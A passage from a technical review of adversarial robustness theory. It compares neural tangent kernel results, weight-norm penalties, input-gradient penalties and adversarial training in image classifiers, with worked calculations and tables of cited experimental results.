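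In the three trained cases the two columns add up to 1, which Dohmatob and Bietti call a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. For quadratic units, this sum follows from Pythagoras' theorem. A model of the form xᵀMx plus a constant has a relative sensitivity of ‖M‖²/‖B‖² and, once training has set the constant, a test error of ‖M − B‖²/‖B‖². Training finds the best approximation to B that the model allows, which makes M perpendicular to the error B − M, so the squared lengths of M and B − M add up to ‖B‖².

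The trade-off therefore arises mainly because a model that has learned less of the target is closer to a constant function, whose output doesn't change when the input is perturbed, rather than from fragile features. Once m reaches d, the tangent model and the fully trained network both recover the target and are exactly as sensitive as it is, so feature learning gives no advantage in robustness.

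Full training can make a network more sensitive than it was before training. This happens when ‖B‖² is larger than about 1 + ‖Γ‖², because the hidden weights then align with a target that changes faster than the random initial function.

### What happens to the initial function

Dohmatob and Bietti next add the initial function back to the tangent model. According to their Theorem 6.2, this does not change the average test error but increases the sensitivity by exactly the untrained network's sensitivity. They conclude that lazy networks inherit fragility from their initialization.

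For m ≥ d, these two statements can't both be true. The test error is then zero, so M must equal B and the model must be exactly as sensitive as the target. Complete training can cancel the initial function here because the tangent model can represent that function. Dohmatob and Bietti report simulations that match both formulas, including at m > d, so they may have computed the error and the sensitivity for different functions.

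Their result for networks in which only the output weights are trained is more plausible. When training is regularized, the function the network computes at initialization adds to both its error and its sensitivity, and this contribution disappears as the regularization goes to zero (Theorem C.1). They treat regularization as a stand-in for early stopping, so stopping early can hurt a network with a large random initial function. Hou and colleagues' network avoids this problem because its initial function is zero.

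Limited data have a similar effect. If a lazy network starts from f₀ and trains to convergence on n examples with squared loss, it reaches

f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X))

The two terms with f₀ cancel at the training inputs but generally not at other inputs, where the remainder has its own input gradient. The basic idea that lazy networks inherit fragility is therefore sound, but it applies when training or data are too limited to remove the initial function.

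### Width, depth and the scale of the weights

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, study how a network's size and initialization affect its sensitivity, which they measure as the average first-order change in the output when the input moves to a random point in a ball. Such random perturbations are much weaker than adversarial attacks. In 784 dimensions, the gradient's component along a random direction is typically only about 1/28 of the gradient's length, so a network can look stable by this measure and still have the short adversarial perturbations that Wang and colleagues found.

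For a lazy network with L layers, width m, o outputs and a common initialization due to He and colleagues, they bound the change per unit of radius by a constant times

√(L³m/d) · e^(−m/L³) + √(o/d)

As the width grows, the first term rises, peaks at m = L³/2 and then falls toward zero. For ten layers the peak is at 500 units, though unknown constants could move it. The bound gets worse with depth, but it improves with depth under an older initialization by LeCun and colleagues, which has half the variance and multiplies the bound by (1/√2)^(L−2), or 1/16 for ten layers.

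An upper bound can't show that depth is harmful, but measurements on MNIST followed the predicted pattern. In networks with 2 to 10 layers, sensitivity first rose and then fell with width. It increased with depth under the first initialization and decreased under the second.

It is doubtful that the second initialization makes deeper networks more robust. It also shrinks the signal passing through each layer, which does not by itself make the predicted class harder to change. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this shrinkage when they warn that such networks are hard to train.

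The same problem affects their comparison of lazy and non-lazy training. Two-layer networks with very small initial weights, of order 1/m², had much lower sensitivity than lazy ones, and the theorem for this case predicts that sensitivity falls as the width grows. But the theorem covers only early training, when the output may still be close to zero. The experiments ran for 50 passes through the data and are better evidence, but we would need to divide the sensitivity by the network's margin to know whether its predictions had become harder to change.

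### The initial kernel on images

All the kernels so far come from random initial weights and depend on the network's architecture, not on training data. Tsilivis and Kempe examined how such kernels behave on MNIST digit images and on a CIFAR-10 task of telling cars from airplanes.

They trained two-layer networks with 1,000 and 10,000 units in the lazy regime and attacked them with perturbations computed from the kernel alone. The attacker needed the architecture and the training data, but not the trained weights. These attacks lowered the networks' accuracy about as much as attacks computed from the networks themselves, and robust accuracy eventually fell to 0%.

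The initial function can't explain this, because the kernel model starts from zero and Tsilivis and Kempe subtracted each network's initial output from its predictions. Removing the initial function, as a mirrored start would, is evidently not enough to make a lazy network robust on images when standard training runs to convergence.

They then split the trained kernel model into one term for each eigenvector vᵢ of the kernel matrix:

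f(x) = Σᵢ λᵢ⁻¹ Θ(x, X) vᵢ vᵢᵀY

Each term is a feature in their sense and can classify inputs by itself. Features with large eigenvalues tended to be robust, and some were recognizable, such as one for the dominant colour and one for horizontal edges. Many with smaller eigenvalues predicted the label but failed under attack and looked like noise. Gradient descent fits the features with large eigenvalues first, so this agrees with Hou and colleagues' result on early stopping, even though image labels contain little noise.

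But keeping only the robust features did not give a satisfactory classifier. Tsilivis and Kempe ranked the features by robustness and built a series of kernel models from the most robust ones. On cars and airplanes, these models had some robustness, which peaked at an intermediate number of features. On the ten MNIST digits, they found no selection that both classified well and stayed robust. Early stopping selects features similarly but more gradually, so it probably achieves less on real images than it does for a smooth target in a few dimensions.

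### How the kernel changes

Tsilivis and Kempe also followed the kernel outside the lazy regime, in a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, once under standard training and once under adversarial training with PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. They compared two kernel matrices A and B by

1 − tr(ABᵀ) / (‖A‖‖B‖)

which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the matrices. Multiplying a kernel by a constant does not affect this distance, so it detects changes in the features and ignores changes in overall scale.

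In both networks, the kernel rotated quickly at first and then slowed down. Under adversarial training, it rotated further but settled much earlier. Under standard training, the kernel's overall size kept growing and ended up orders of magnitude larger than under adversarial training. Since the kernel measures similarity between inputs, Tsilivis and Kempe suggest that a robust network needs a more conservative measure of similarity.

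They also tracked the 20 largest eigenvalues, where the robust features of the initial kernels tend to be. Adversarial training changed the corresponding features more than standard training did and gave them a larger share of the sum of squared eigenvalues. They conclude that adversarial training makes a network learn new robust features and rely more on robust features relative to fragile ones.

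That is closest to the strengthening account, but the evidence is indirect. Tsilivis and Kempe infer from kernels of infinitely wide networks that the top features are robust, and did not attack the learned features one at a time. Both networks also started from random weights, but testing purification would require following the kernel from the end of standard training.

When Tsilivis and Kempe trained on MNIST with one-step attacks instead of PGD, the share of the top eigenvalues fell below its level under standard training. They link this to the sudden failure of one-step adversarial training that Andriushchenko and Flammarion studied.

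Adversarial training changes the inputs as well as the weights, so a kernel matrix computed on perturbed images can change because the perturbations have changed, even if the features have not. *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) describes a design that can separate the two effects by computing two kernels after every epoch, one on unperturbed images and one on adversarial images. It does this for standard training and three kinds of adversarial training.

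### Whether a learned kernel can be robust

In principle it can, and the reason is simple. Take a two-layer ReLU network after training, with hidden weights wᵢ and thresholds bᵢ. Its output is

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ (wᵢ·x − bᵢ) · 1[unit i is on at x after training]

If we fix which units are on for which inputs and let the weights and thresholds in the first bracket vary freely, we get exactly the functions that the network's kernel at the end of training can represent. The trained network is one of these functions, so if it is robust, its kernel can represent at least one robust function.

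This is compatible with Allen-Zhu and Li's impossibility theorem, which covers only the initial kernel. Adversarial training makes the network robust in their setting, so the kernel at the end of training can represent a robust classifier.

A model that can represent a robust function won't necessarily learn it in training. In a small experiment, Tsilivis and Kempe linearized their CIFAR-10 network at initialization, after 25 passes of adversarial training, or after 50. They then adversarially trained the linearized model, whose kernel can no longer change. Training did not collapse in any of the three cases, but it seemed to stagnate compared with training of the full network. The earlier they linearized, the larger the gap between ordinary and robust accuracy.

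Kernels from later in adversarial training therefore seem to support robustness better, as one would expect if feature learning improves robustness. But part of the advantage may come from the function the network had already learned, since a model linearized after 50 passes starts from that function. Isolating the kernel's effect would require discarding the function, keeping the learned kernel, and training again from zero.

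## What the theories predict for weight and gradient penalties

For a large image network, one step of adversarial training takes about four times as long as a step of standard training, according to Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues. An input-gradient penalty takes less computation than adversarial training, and weight decay adds almost none. Either penalty would therefore be a useful substitute if it changed a network's features in the same way as adversarial training. The theories mostly suggest that weight-norm penalties would not do this, and proofs show that they fail in several settings. For networks that learn features, no theorem shows that input-gradient penalties fail, and rough calculations suggest that they could work.

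### Fixed features

When a model's features are fixed, adversarial training can reduce to a norm penalty. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, study kernel regression, where the model f(x) = ⟨f, φ(x)⟩ is linear in a fixed and possibly infinite list of features φ(x). Their attacker changes the features instead of the input, by adding any vector v of length at most δ to φ(x). The inner product ⟨f, v⟩ can then take any value between −δ‖f‖ and δ‖f‖, so the worst-case squared loss is

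(|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)²

This is the formula for linear regression again, with the kernel norm in place of the dual norm. Expanding it and averaging over the examples gives

average of (y − f(x))² + 2δ‖f‖ · average of |y − f(x)| + δ²‖f‖²

Without the middle term, this would be kernel ridge regression with coefficient δ². The middle term makes the penalty stronger when the model fits badly. Ribeiro and colleagues find the minimum by solving a series of weighted ridge regressions. Their formulas imply a final ridge coefficient of δ² plus δ times the average absolute error divided by ‖f‖. With δ = 0.1, an average absolute error of 0.5 and a norm of 2, the coefficient is 0.01 + 0.025 = 0.035. Adversarial training on fixed features therefore produces the same function as a ridge regression with suitable weights and coefficient. The practical advantage of adversarial training is that one can choose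 δ without knowing how noisy the labels are.

An attacker who can change only the input is weaker. Moving x to x + Δ changes the features by φ(x + Δ) − φ(x), and if this difference is no longer than δ, the feature attacker could have made the same change. The formula is thus an upper bound on the loss under input attacks. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), the squared length of the difference is 2 − 2exp(−γ‖Δ‖²). With γ = 1 and δ = 0.1, the bound covers perturbations of length up to 0.071. (The paper's table of kernels has δ where this calculation gives δ², which would wrongly allow a length of 0.23.)

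The bound can be very loose, because most changes to the features do not correspond to any change in the input. With labels of +1 and −1, a model's output keeps the correct sign under every allowed perturbation if |y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖ is below 1. On the sparse data of Allen-Zhu and Li, no function in the initial neural tangent kernel model is robust, so no such function can satisfy this condition on most inputs. A ridge penalty can still make the norm small there, but the model then no longer fits the labels.

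### Lazy networks

The lower bound of Wang and colleagues applies to any training method, including any penalty, as long as the weights end up in the lazy region. Inside that region, the input gradient typically has length at least √d/4, which is 7 for an MNIST image. A gradient penalty can't push it lower without moving the weights out of the region.

Weight decay that only multiplied every weight by the same factor wouldn't help either, since it would change no prediction.

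Weight decay could make a difference in practice because it acts together with the loss. Suppose a unit's weights are w⁰ + u, where w⁰ is the random start and u is what training has added. Weight decay shrinks w⁰, while the loss keeps renewing u. Once a fraction c of w⁰ is left, the network makes the same predictions as one with weights w⁰ + u/c, so the learned part grows relative to the random start. In the MNIST experiments, robust networks appeared once units could move about 25/√m from their start. A network with learned parts of length 10/√m would match that distance when weight decay had shrunk the starting weights by 60%.

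The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that weight decay helps a lazy network by erasing its random initialization. But erasing it doesn't guarantee robustness. The robust networks in those experiments came from adversarial training, and what standard training adds may itself be fragile.

### The regularizer in Theorem 5.1

For networks that do learn features, Allen-Zhu and Li build a weight penalty into the training that they analyse. For each hidden unit they add

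λ (‖w‖²/2 + ‖w‖³/3)

to the loss. The squared term is ordinary weight decay. They describe the cubic term as an analogue of weight decay combined with batch normalization, a common technique that rescales the activations in a layer. The coefficient λ is 1/d times a factor that grows extremely slowly with d. (The main text prints this factor with four nested logarithms and the appendix with three.) They add that the result extends to other values of λ.

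Under Theorem 5.1, standard training with this regularizer still produces a network for which a perturbation of length 1/k^(0.5+10c), for a small constant c, changes nearly every prediction. This remains true after as many as d^(log d)/η steps, where η is the learning rate. That number grows faster than any polynomial in d, so the penalty has enough time to take effect. In Theorem 5.3, adversarial training with the same regularizer at the same strength then makes the network robust to perturbations up to length 1/k^(0.5+c). Only the training inputs changed, so the regularizer can't be the reason for the robustness.

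The regularizer fails because it shrinks the feature and the dense mixture by the same percentage. Each step of gradient descent multiplies a unit's weights by 1 − ηλ(1 + ‖w‖) and adds a term from the loss, so only the loss term can change the ratio of the feature to the mixture.

A rough calculation gives that ratio. Averaged over all inputs, each dictionary element's correlation with the label is of order 1/d. The unit for element j is on whenever that element is active, so the loss adds about 1/d in the direction of element j. For any other element, the correlation counts only on the fraction k/d of inputs where the unit is on, so the loss adds about (k/d) · (1/d) in that direction. The ratio is k/d, which is the size of the mixture in the theory, and λ doesn't appear in it.

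In an example with d = 1,000,000 elements, k = 144 are active in each input. This matches the case k = d^0.36 for which Allen-Zhu and Li state their main theorems, but the example and its figures are illustrations, not their results. There is one unit per element, with a feature of length 1 and an amount k/d = 0.000144 of every other element. The squared length of this mixture of other elements is d · (k/d)² = k²/d, or about 0.021, so removing it reduces the unit's squared weight norm by only 2%. With the cubic term included, the penalty falls by 2.4%.

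A step in Allen-Zhu and Li's proof (Claim F.17) confirms this in general by showing that removing the mixtures from all the units changes the total penalty by an amount that goes to zero as d grows. Their CIFAR-10 experiments are consistent with this. After standard training with a weight decay coefficient of 0.0001, ResNet-34 still had 0.0% accuracy under each of four attacks.

None of this covers an ℓ₁ penalty, which could behave very differently. If the dictionary elements are the coordinate axes, the feature in the example contributes 1 to a unit's ℓ₁ norm and the mixture contributes 144. An ℓ₁ penalty subtracts the same amount from every coordinate, whatever its size, so a coefficient between about k/d² and 1/d would stop the mixture from growing while the feature still grew. But this works only if the weights are written in terms of the dictionary. If the elements lie at arbitrary angles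 to the axes, removing the mixture lowers the ℓ₁ norm by only about 1%.

### What the input gradient registers

The mixtures have a much larger effect on the input gradient, because they add up across units. In the example, about 144 units are on for a typical input, and the gradient is the sum of their weight vectors. The features are perpendicular to one another and each has length 1, so their sum has length √144 = 12. The mixtures all point in nearly the same direction and each has length 0.144, so their sum has length 144 × 0.144, or about 21. The two sums are almost perpendicular, so the gradient has length √(12² + 21²), or about 24. Removing the mixtures reduces that length by half, to 12.

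A gradient penalty can therefore be sensitive to the mixture when weight decay is almost insensitive to it, and this difference grows with the dimension d. The mixture makes up about k²/d of a unit's squared weight norm, while its part of the gradient is k^1.5/√d times as long as the features' part. When k lies between d^(1/3) and d^(1/2), the mixture's share of the squared norm goes to zero as d increases, while the gradient ratio grows, though slowly. If d were a trillion and k again d^0.36, the mixture would account for 0.04% of the squared weight norm, and the gradient ratio would be three.

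The limit of d^(1/3) fits the theory. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that adversarial training beats standard training for k between d^0.3334 and d^0.3999, and the mixtures begin to dominate the gradient at about the lower end of this range.

Their robustness result also needs only FGM, an attack that uses nothing except the input gradient at the unperturbed input. The appendix shows why this is enough. During adversarial training, for nearly all inputs and every perturbation δ within the radius,

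f(x + δ) = f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ

up to an error of order 1/log d. The attack is too weak to change much about which units are on, so the network is almost linear within the radius. The smallest margin that an attacker can reach is then about y f(x) − τ‖∇f(x)‖₂, and adversarial training comes close to minimizing the average of

ℓ( y f(x) − τ‖∇f(x)‖₂ )

This is an input-gradient penalty inside the loss. That doesn't prove that gradient descent on such a penalty would purify the features, because two objectives with nearly equal values can have different gradients. But purification theory gives no reason to expect the penalty to fail.

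### Where gradient penalties and adversarial training differ

One can compare the slopes directly in a two-layer network with activation function σ. Let δ be the FGM perturbation. Apart from a factor that depends on the loss and the output weight, adversarial training changes the weights of unit i by

σ′(wᵢ·(x + δ)) (x + δ)

while the penalty inside the loss changes them by

σ′(wᵢ·x) (x + δ) + σ″(wᵢ·x) (wᵢ·δ) x

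The perturbed input x + δ appears in both adversarial training and training with a gradient penalty, so the latter is partly training on perturbed inputs. But adversarial training uses the activation pattern at the perturbed input, while the penalty uses the pattern at the original one. The term with σ″ corrects for this difference to first order. A ReLU's second derivative is zero except at its threshold, where it is undefined, so the correction disappears with ReLU units. The penalty then can't account for units that the attack would switch on or off.

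This hardly matters at small radii but can matter a great deal at larger ones. Consider again a sparse input with 10,000 coordinates, 25 of them active with strength 0.2, and a network with one unit per coordinate and thresholds of 0.05. Without an attack, the output is 25 × 0.15 = 3.75. Now suppose the attacker changes every coordinate by 0.06. The gradient involves only the 25 active units, so an estimate based on it has the output falling to 2.25. But the worst attack also switches on the other 9,975 units at 0.01 each, which lowers the output to −97.5.

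A penalty computed at the original input can't account for those units, and FGM can't either because it uses the same gradient. Starting PGD from a random point would switch some of them on and change the prediction, so the choice of attack can matter as much as the choice between attacks and penalties.

A network can also satisfy a gradient penalty without becoming more robust. Multiplying all weights and thresholds by a factor s doesn't change any prediction, but a penalty on the output's gradient falls when s shrinks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues penalize the loss gradient, and that penalty can also fall when s grows, because the loss is nearly flat for very confident predictions.

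The table shows this for the example with 144 active elements, using the logistic loss, an ℓ₂ radius of 0.06 and an input with a margin of 1 at the original scale. The calculation treats the network as linear within the radius.

| Network | Scale of weights | Loss plus gradient penalty | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| With mixtures | 1 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Without mixtures | 1 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
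| With mixtures | 10 | 0.0007 | 4.41 |
| Without mixtures | 10 | 0.0004 | 0.06 |

At the original scale, the penalty clearly favours the purified network. At ten times the scale, the penalized loss is close to zero for both networks, even though one is fragile. Adversarial training avoids this problem because its worst-case loss rises when a fragile network becomes more confident. Weight decay would help by keeping the weights from growing, so it could be useful alongside a gradient penalty even if it does little by itself.

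Measurements by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that small loss gradients can make a network look more robust than it is. They ran a ten-step PGD attack on a standard-trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, using 10,000 ImageNet images, and the network withstood it on 0.25% of them. The ℓ₁ norm of the loss gradient averaged 0.03 on those images, compared with about 3,000 on the others. AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, reduced the network's accuracy to 0.00%. PGD probably failed on the 0.25% because their gradients were too small to guide the attack.

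### Strengthening and separation

If adversarial training strengthens robust features, weight decay could be harmful. In the earlier example from Li and Li's patch model, an image has one robust patch of strength 3 and a hundred non-robust patches of strength 1. Once the activation is in its linear part, the robust filter Au gives a score of about 3A and the non-robust filter Bv gives about 100B. To give the same score, the robust filter needs a norm about 33 times as large, so weight decay favours the non-robust feature.

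The robust filter has the smaller input gradient per unit of score. Against an ℓ∞ attack, the relevant measure is the gradient's ℓ₁ norm, which is A for the robust filter and 100B for the non-robust one, or 1/3 and 1 per unit of score.

However, a network in this model can easily shrink the loss-gradient penalty by making confident predictions, without becoming robust. At a radius of 1, the attack cancels the non-robust feature, so a network that relies only on that feature has a worst-case logistic loss of about 0.69 however large B becomes. If the same network gives a score of 5, its ordinary loss plus the penalty is only 0.04. Since the non-robust feature grows first, the penalty may become small before the network learns the robust feature at all.

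A theorem by Frei and colleagues comes close to proving that weight penalties fail for averaged features. The fragile networks in the theorem are the stationary points of a problem that minimizes the weight norm at a fixed margin. Adding a weight-norm penalty to the loss is a looser version of the same minimization, so it probably produces the same kind of network, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

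Averaged units have the smaller weight norm, as the example with 50 clusters per class showed, but the more robust network again has the smaller input gradient. With 10,000 dimensions, 100 clusters and an output of 1, the gradient at a cluster centre has length 0.1 for the averaged linear classifier and 0.02 for Frei and colleagues' robust network.

In all three accounts, a more robust solution has a smaller input gradient, by a factor of two, three or five in these examples. If a gradient penalty makes a network robust, that is evidence against the claim that only adversarial training can do so, but it doesn't help us decide which account is right.

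### Experiments with gradient penalties

The results of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues support the importance of smooth activations. They took a pretrained ResNet-50, replaced its ReLUs with a smooth alternative, either GeLU or SiLU, and briefly retrained it. They then applied either the gradient penalty or adversarial training with three-step PGD. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet in percent, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255.

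| Activation | Gradient penalty: ordinary | Gradient penalty: robust | Adversarial training: ordinary | Adversarial training: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9 | 6.8 | 59.5 | 31.6 |
| GeLU | 60.3 | 30.0 | 59.3 | 32.6 |
| SiLU | 61.8 | 30.6 | 60.6 | 33.4 |

Replacing ReLU with GeLU raised robust accuracy by 23 percentage points under the gradient penalty and by 1 under adversarial training. The update formulas predict this direction, but a missing correction for switching units doesn't obviously explain why the ReLU network's ordinary accuracy fell to 17% under the penalty. The penalty seems to have made that network very hard to train. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found that training could collapse with smooth activations if they used a non-adaptive optimizer or too high a learning rate, which may partly explain why earlier attempts with gradient penalties did poorly.

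On CIFAR-10, with an 18-layer network and a radius of 8/255, the penalty gave 39.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 77.7% ordinary accuracy. Adversarial training gave higher robust accuracy (42.1%) but lower ordinary accuracy (69.8%).

For the vision transformer on ImageNet, the gap between the penalty and adversarial training under a 100-step PGD attack grew with the radius but stayed below 10 points up to 32/255. At the original images, the two networks were almost indistinguishable. The loss gradient had an average ℓ₂ length of 0.31 in both, compared with 28.7 after standard training, and the average size of the second derivatives was 0.79 with the penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training. Between an image and its attacked version, however, the loss surface curved much more sharply in the penalized network, as expected when the penalty acts only at the original images. This sharper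 curvature probably accounts for much of the remaining gap.

Computing the penalty at randomly perturbed images instead raised robust accuracy only from 51.7% to 52.0%. Computing it at adversarially perturbed images gave 56.5%, slightly more than adversarial training's 56.1%. But that network had already gone through full adversarial training and was then fine-tuned for only one pass, so nearly all its robustness came from the earlier training.

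In the theorem, FGM is sufficient because the network is nearly linear, but this near-linearity can break down on real networks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw this happen, and so did Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues when they trained the transformer on one-step attacks from random starting points. After 57 epochs, its accuracy was 52% under the one-step attack but 9.8% under 100-step PGD. Training with the gradient penalty did not collapse, and the network trained that way was already 0.8 points ahead just before the other one failed.

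There is good evidence that the penalized transformer did not simply exploit the loophole of confident predictions. AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients. The penalized network was also more accurate against perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network (63.6%) than against perturbations computed on itself (54%). A network that merely hid its gradients would tend to show the opposite. The weight decay and label smoothing in the training recipe may both have helped, as label smoothing discourages overconfident predictions.

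### Penalizing the direction of the gradient

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tried a penalty that does not depend on the gradient's length. The penalty is smaller when the input gradient of a likely class's score lines up with the edges in the image. A transformer trained this way had 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 0% after standard training.

Purification could explain this result. In the example with 144 active elements, the cosine between the gradient and the sum of the active features is about 12/24 = 0.5 with the mixtures and 1 without them, so the mixtures affect the gradient's direction as well as its length. But edges may be robust features, in which case the strengthening account explains the result equally well.

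A similar penalty that aligned only the absolute values of the gradient with the edges didn't make the network robust. The network satisfied the penalty with gradients whose signs flipped rapidly across the image.

### Whether the features are the same

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared the networks' input gradients but not their hidden features. In both robust transformers, the sizes of the gradients correlated with the image's edges at 0.57, compared with −0.44 after standard training. But the adversarially trained network's gradients had more values very close to zero, almost all of them in the green colour channel. On images that it misclassified, its gradients were concentrated at large values, while many of the penalized network's were small. The two networks therefore learned different functions, but these differences do not show how similar their hidden units were.

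Training with the penalty and adversarial training both started from standard-trained weights, so one could compare r, the part of each unit's weight change that is perpendicular to its starting weights, between the two. If both remove the same dense mixture, each unit's r should point in nearly the same direction under either kind of training. If the two produce similar robustness but unrelated r vectors, that would mean the network can become robust in more than one way.

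The runs would have to be short. Allen-Zhu and Li warn that, with weight decay, units can change so much in a long run that two of them swap places, which would make a unit-by-unit comparison meaningless.

### Predictions by theory and penalty

In the table, "proved" means that the prediction is a theorem that holds under its own assumptions. "Inferred" means that the prediction comes from a calculation or an extension of a theorem. "Untested" means that the sources discussed above include no direct experiment on the prediction.

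| Theory or setting | Weight-norm penalty | Input-gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel regression with attacks on the features | Proved: adversarial training adds a norm term inside the loss | Proved: the same term, since the gradient with respect to the features is f itself |
| Lazy networks with an ordinary random start | Proved: no help while the weights stay in the lazy region. Untested: whether weight decay can usefully move them out | Proved: no help while the weights stay in the lazy region |
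| Initial neural tangent kernel on sparse data | Proved: no help | Proved: no help |
| Purification | Proved: no help from the regularizer in Theorem 5.1. Untested: ℓ₁ penalties | Inferred: removes the mixtures at small radii. Untested: whether the hidden features change as in adversarial training |
| Strengthening of robust features | Inferred: favours the fragile feature | Inferred: favours the robust feature, unless confident predictions flatten the loss first. Untested in hidden units |
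| Separation of averaged features | Proved: no help when the norm is minimized at a fixed margin. Inferred: no help from an added penalty | Inferred: favours separate features. Untested in hidden units |
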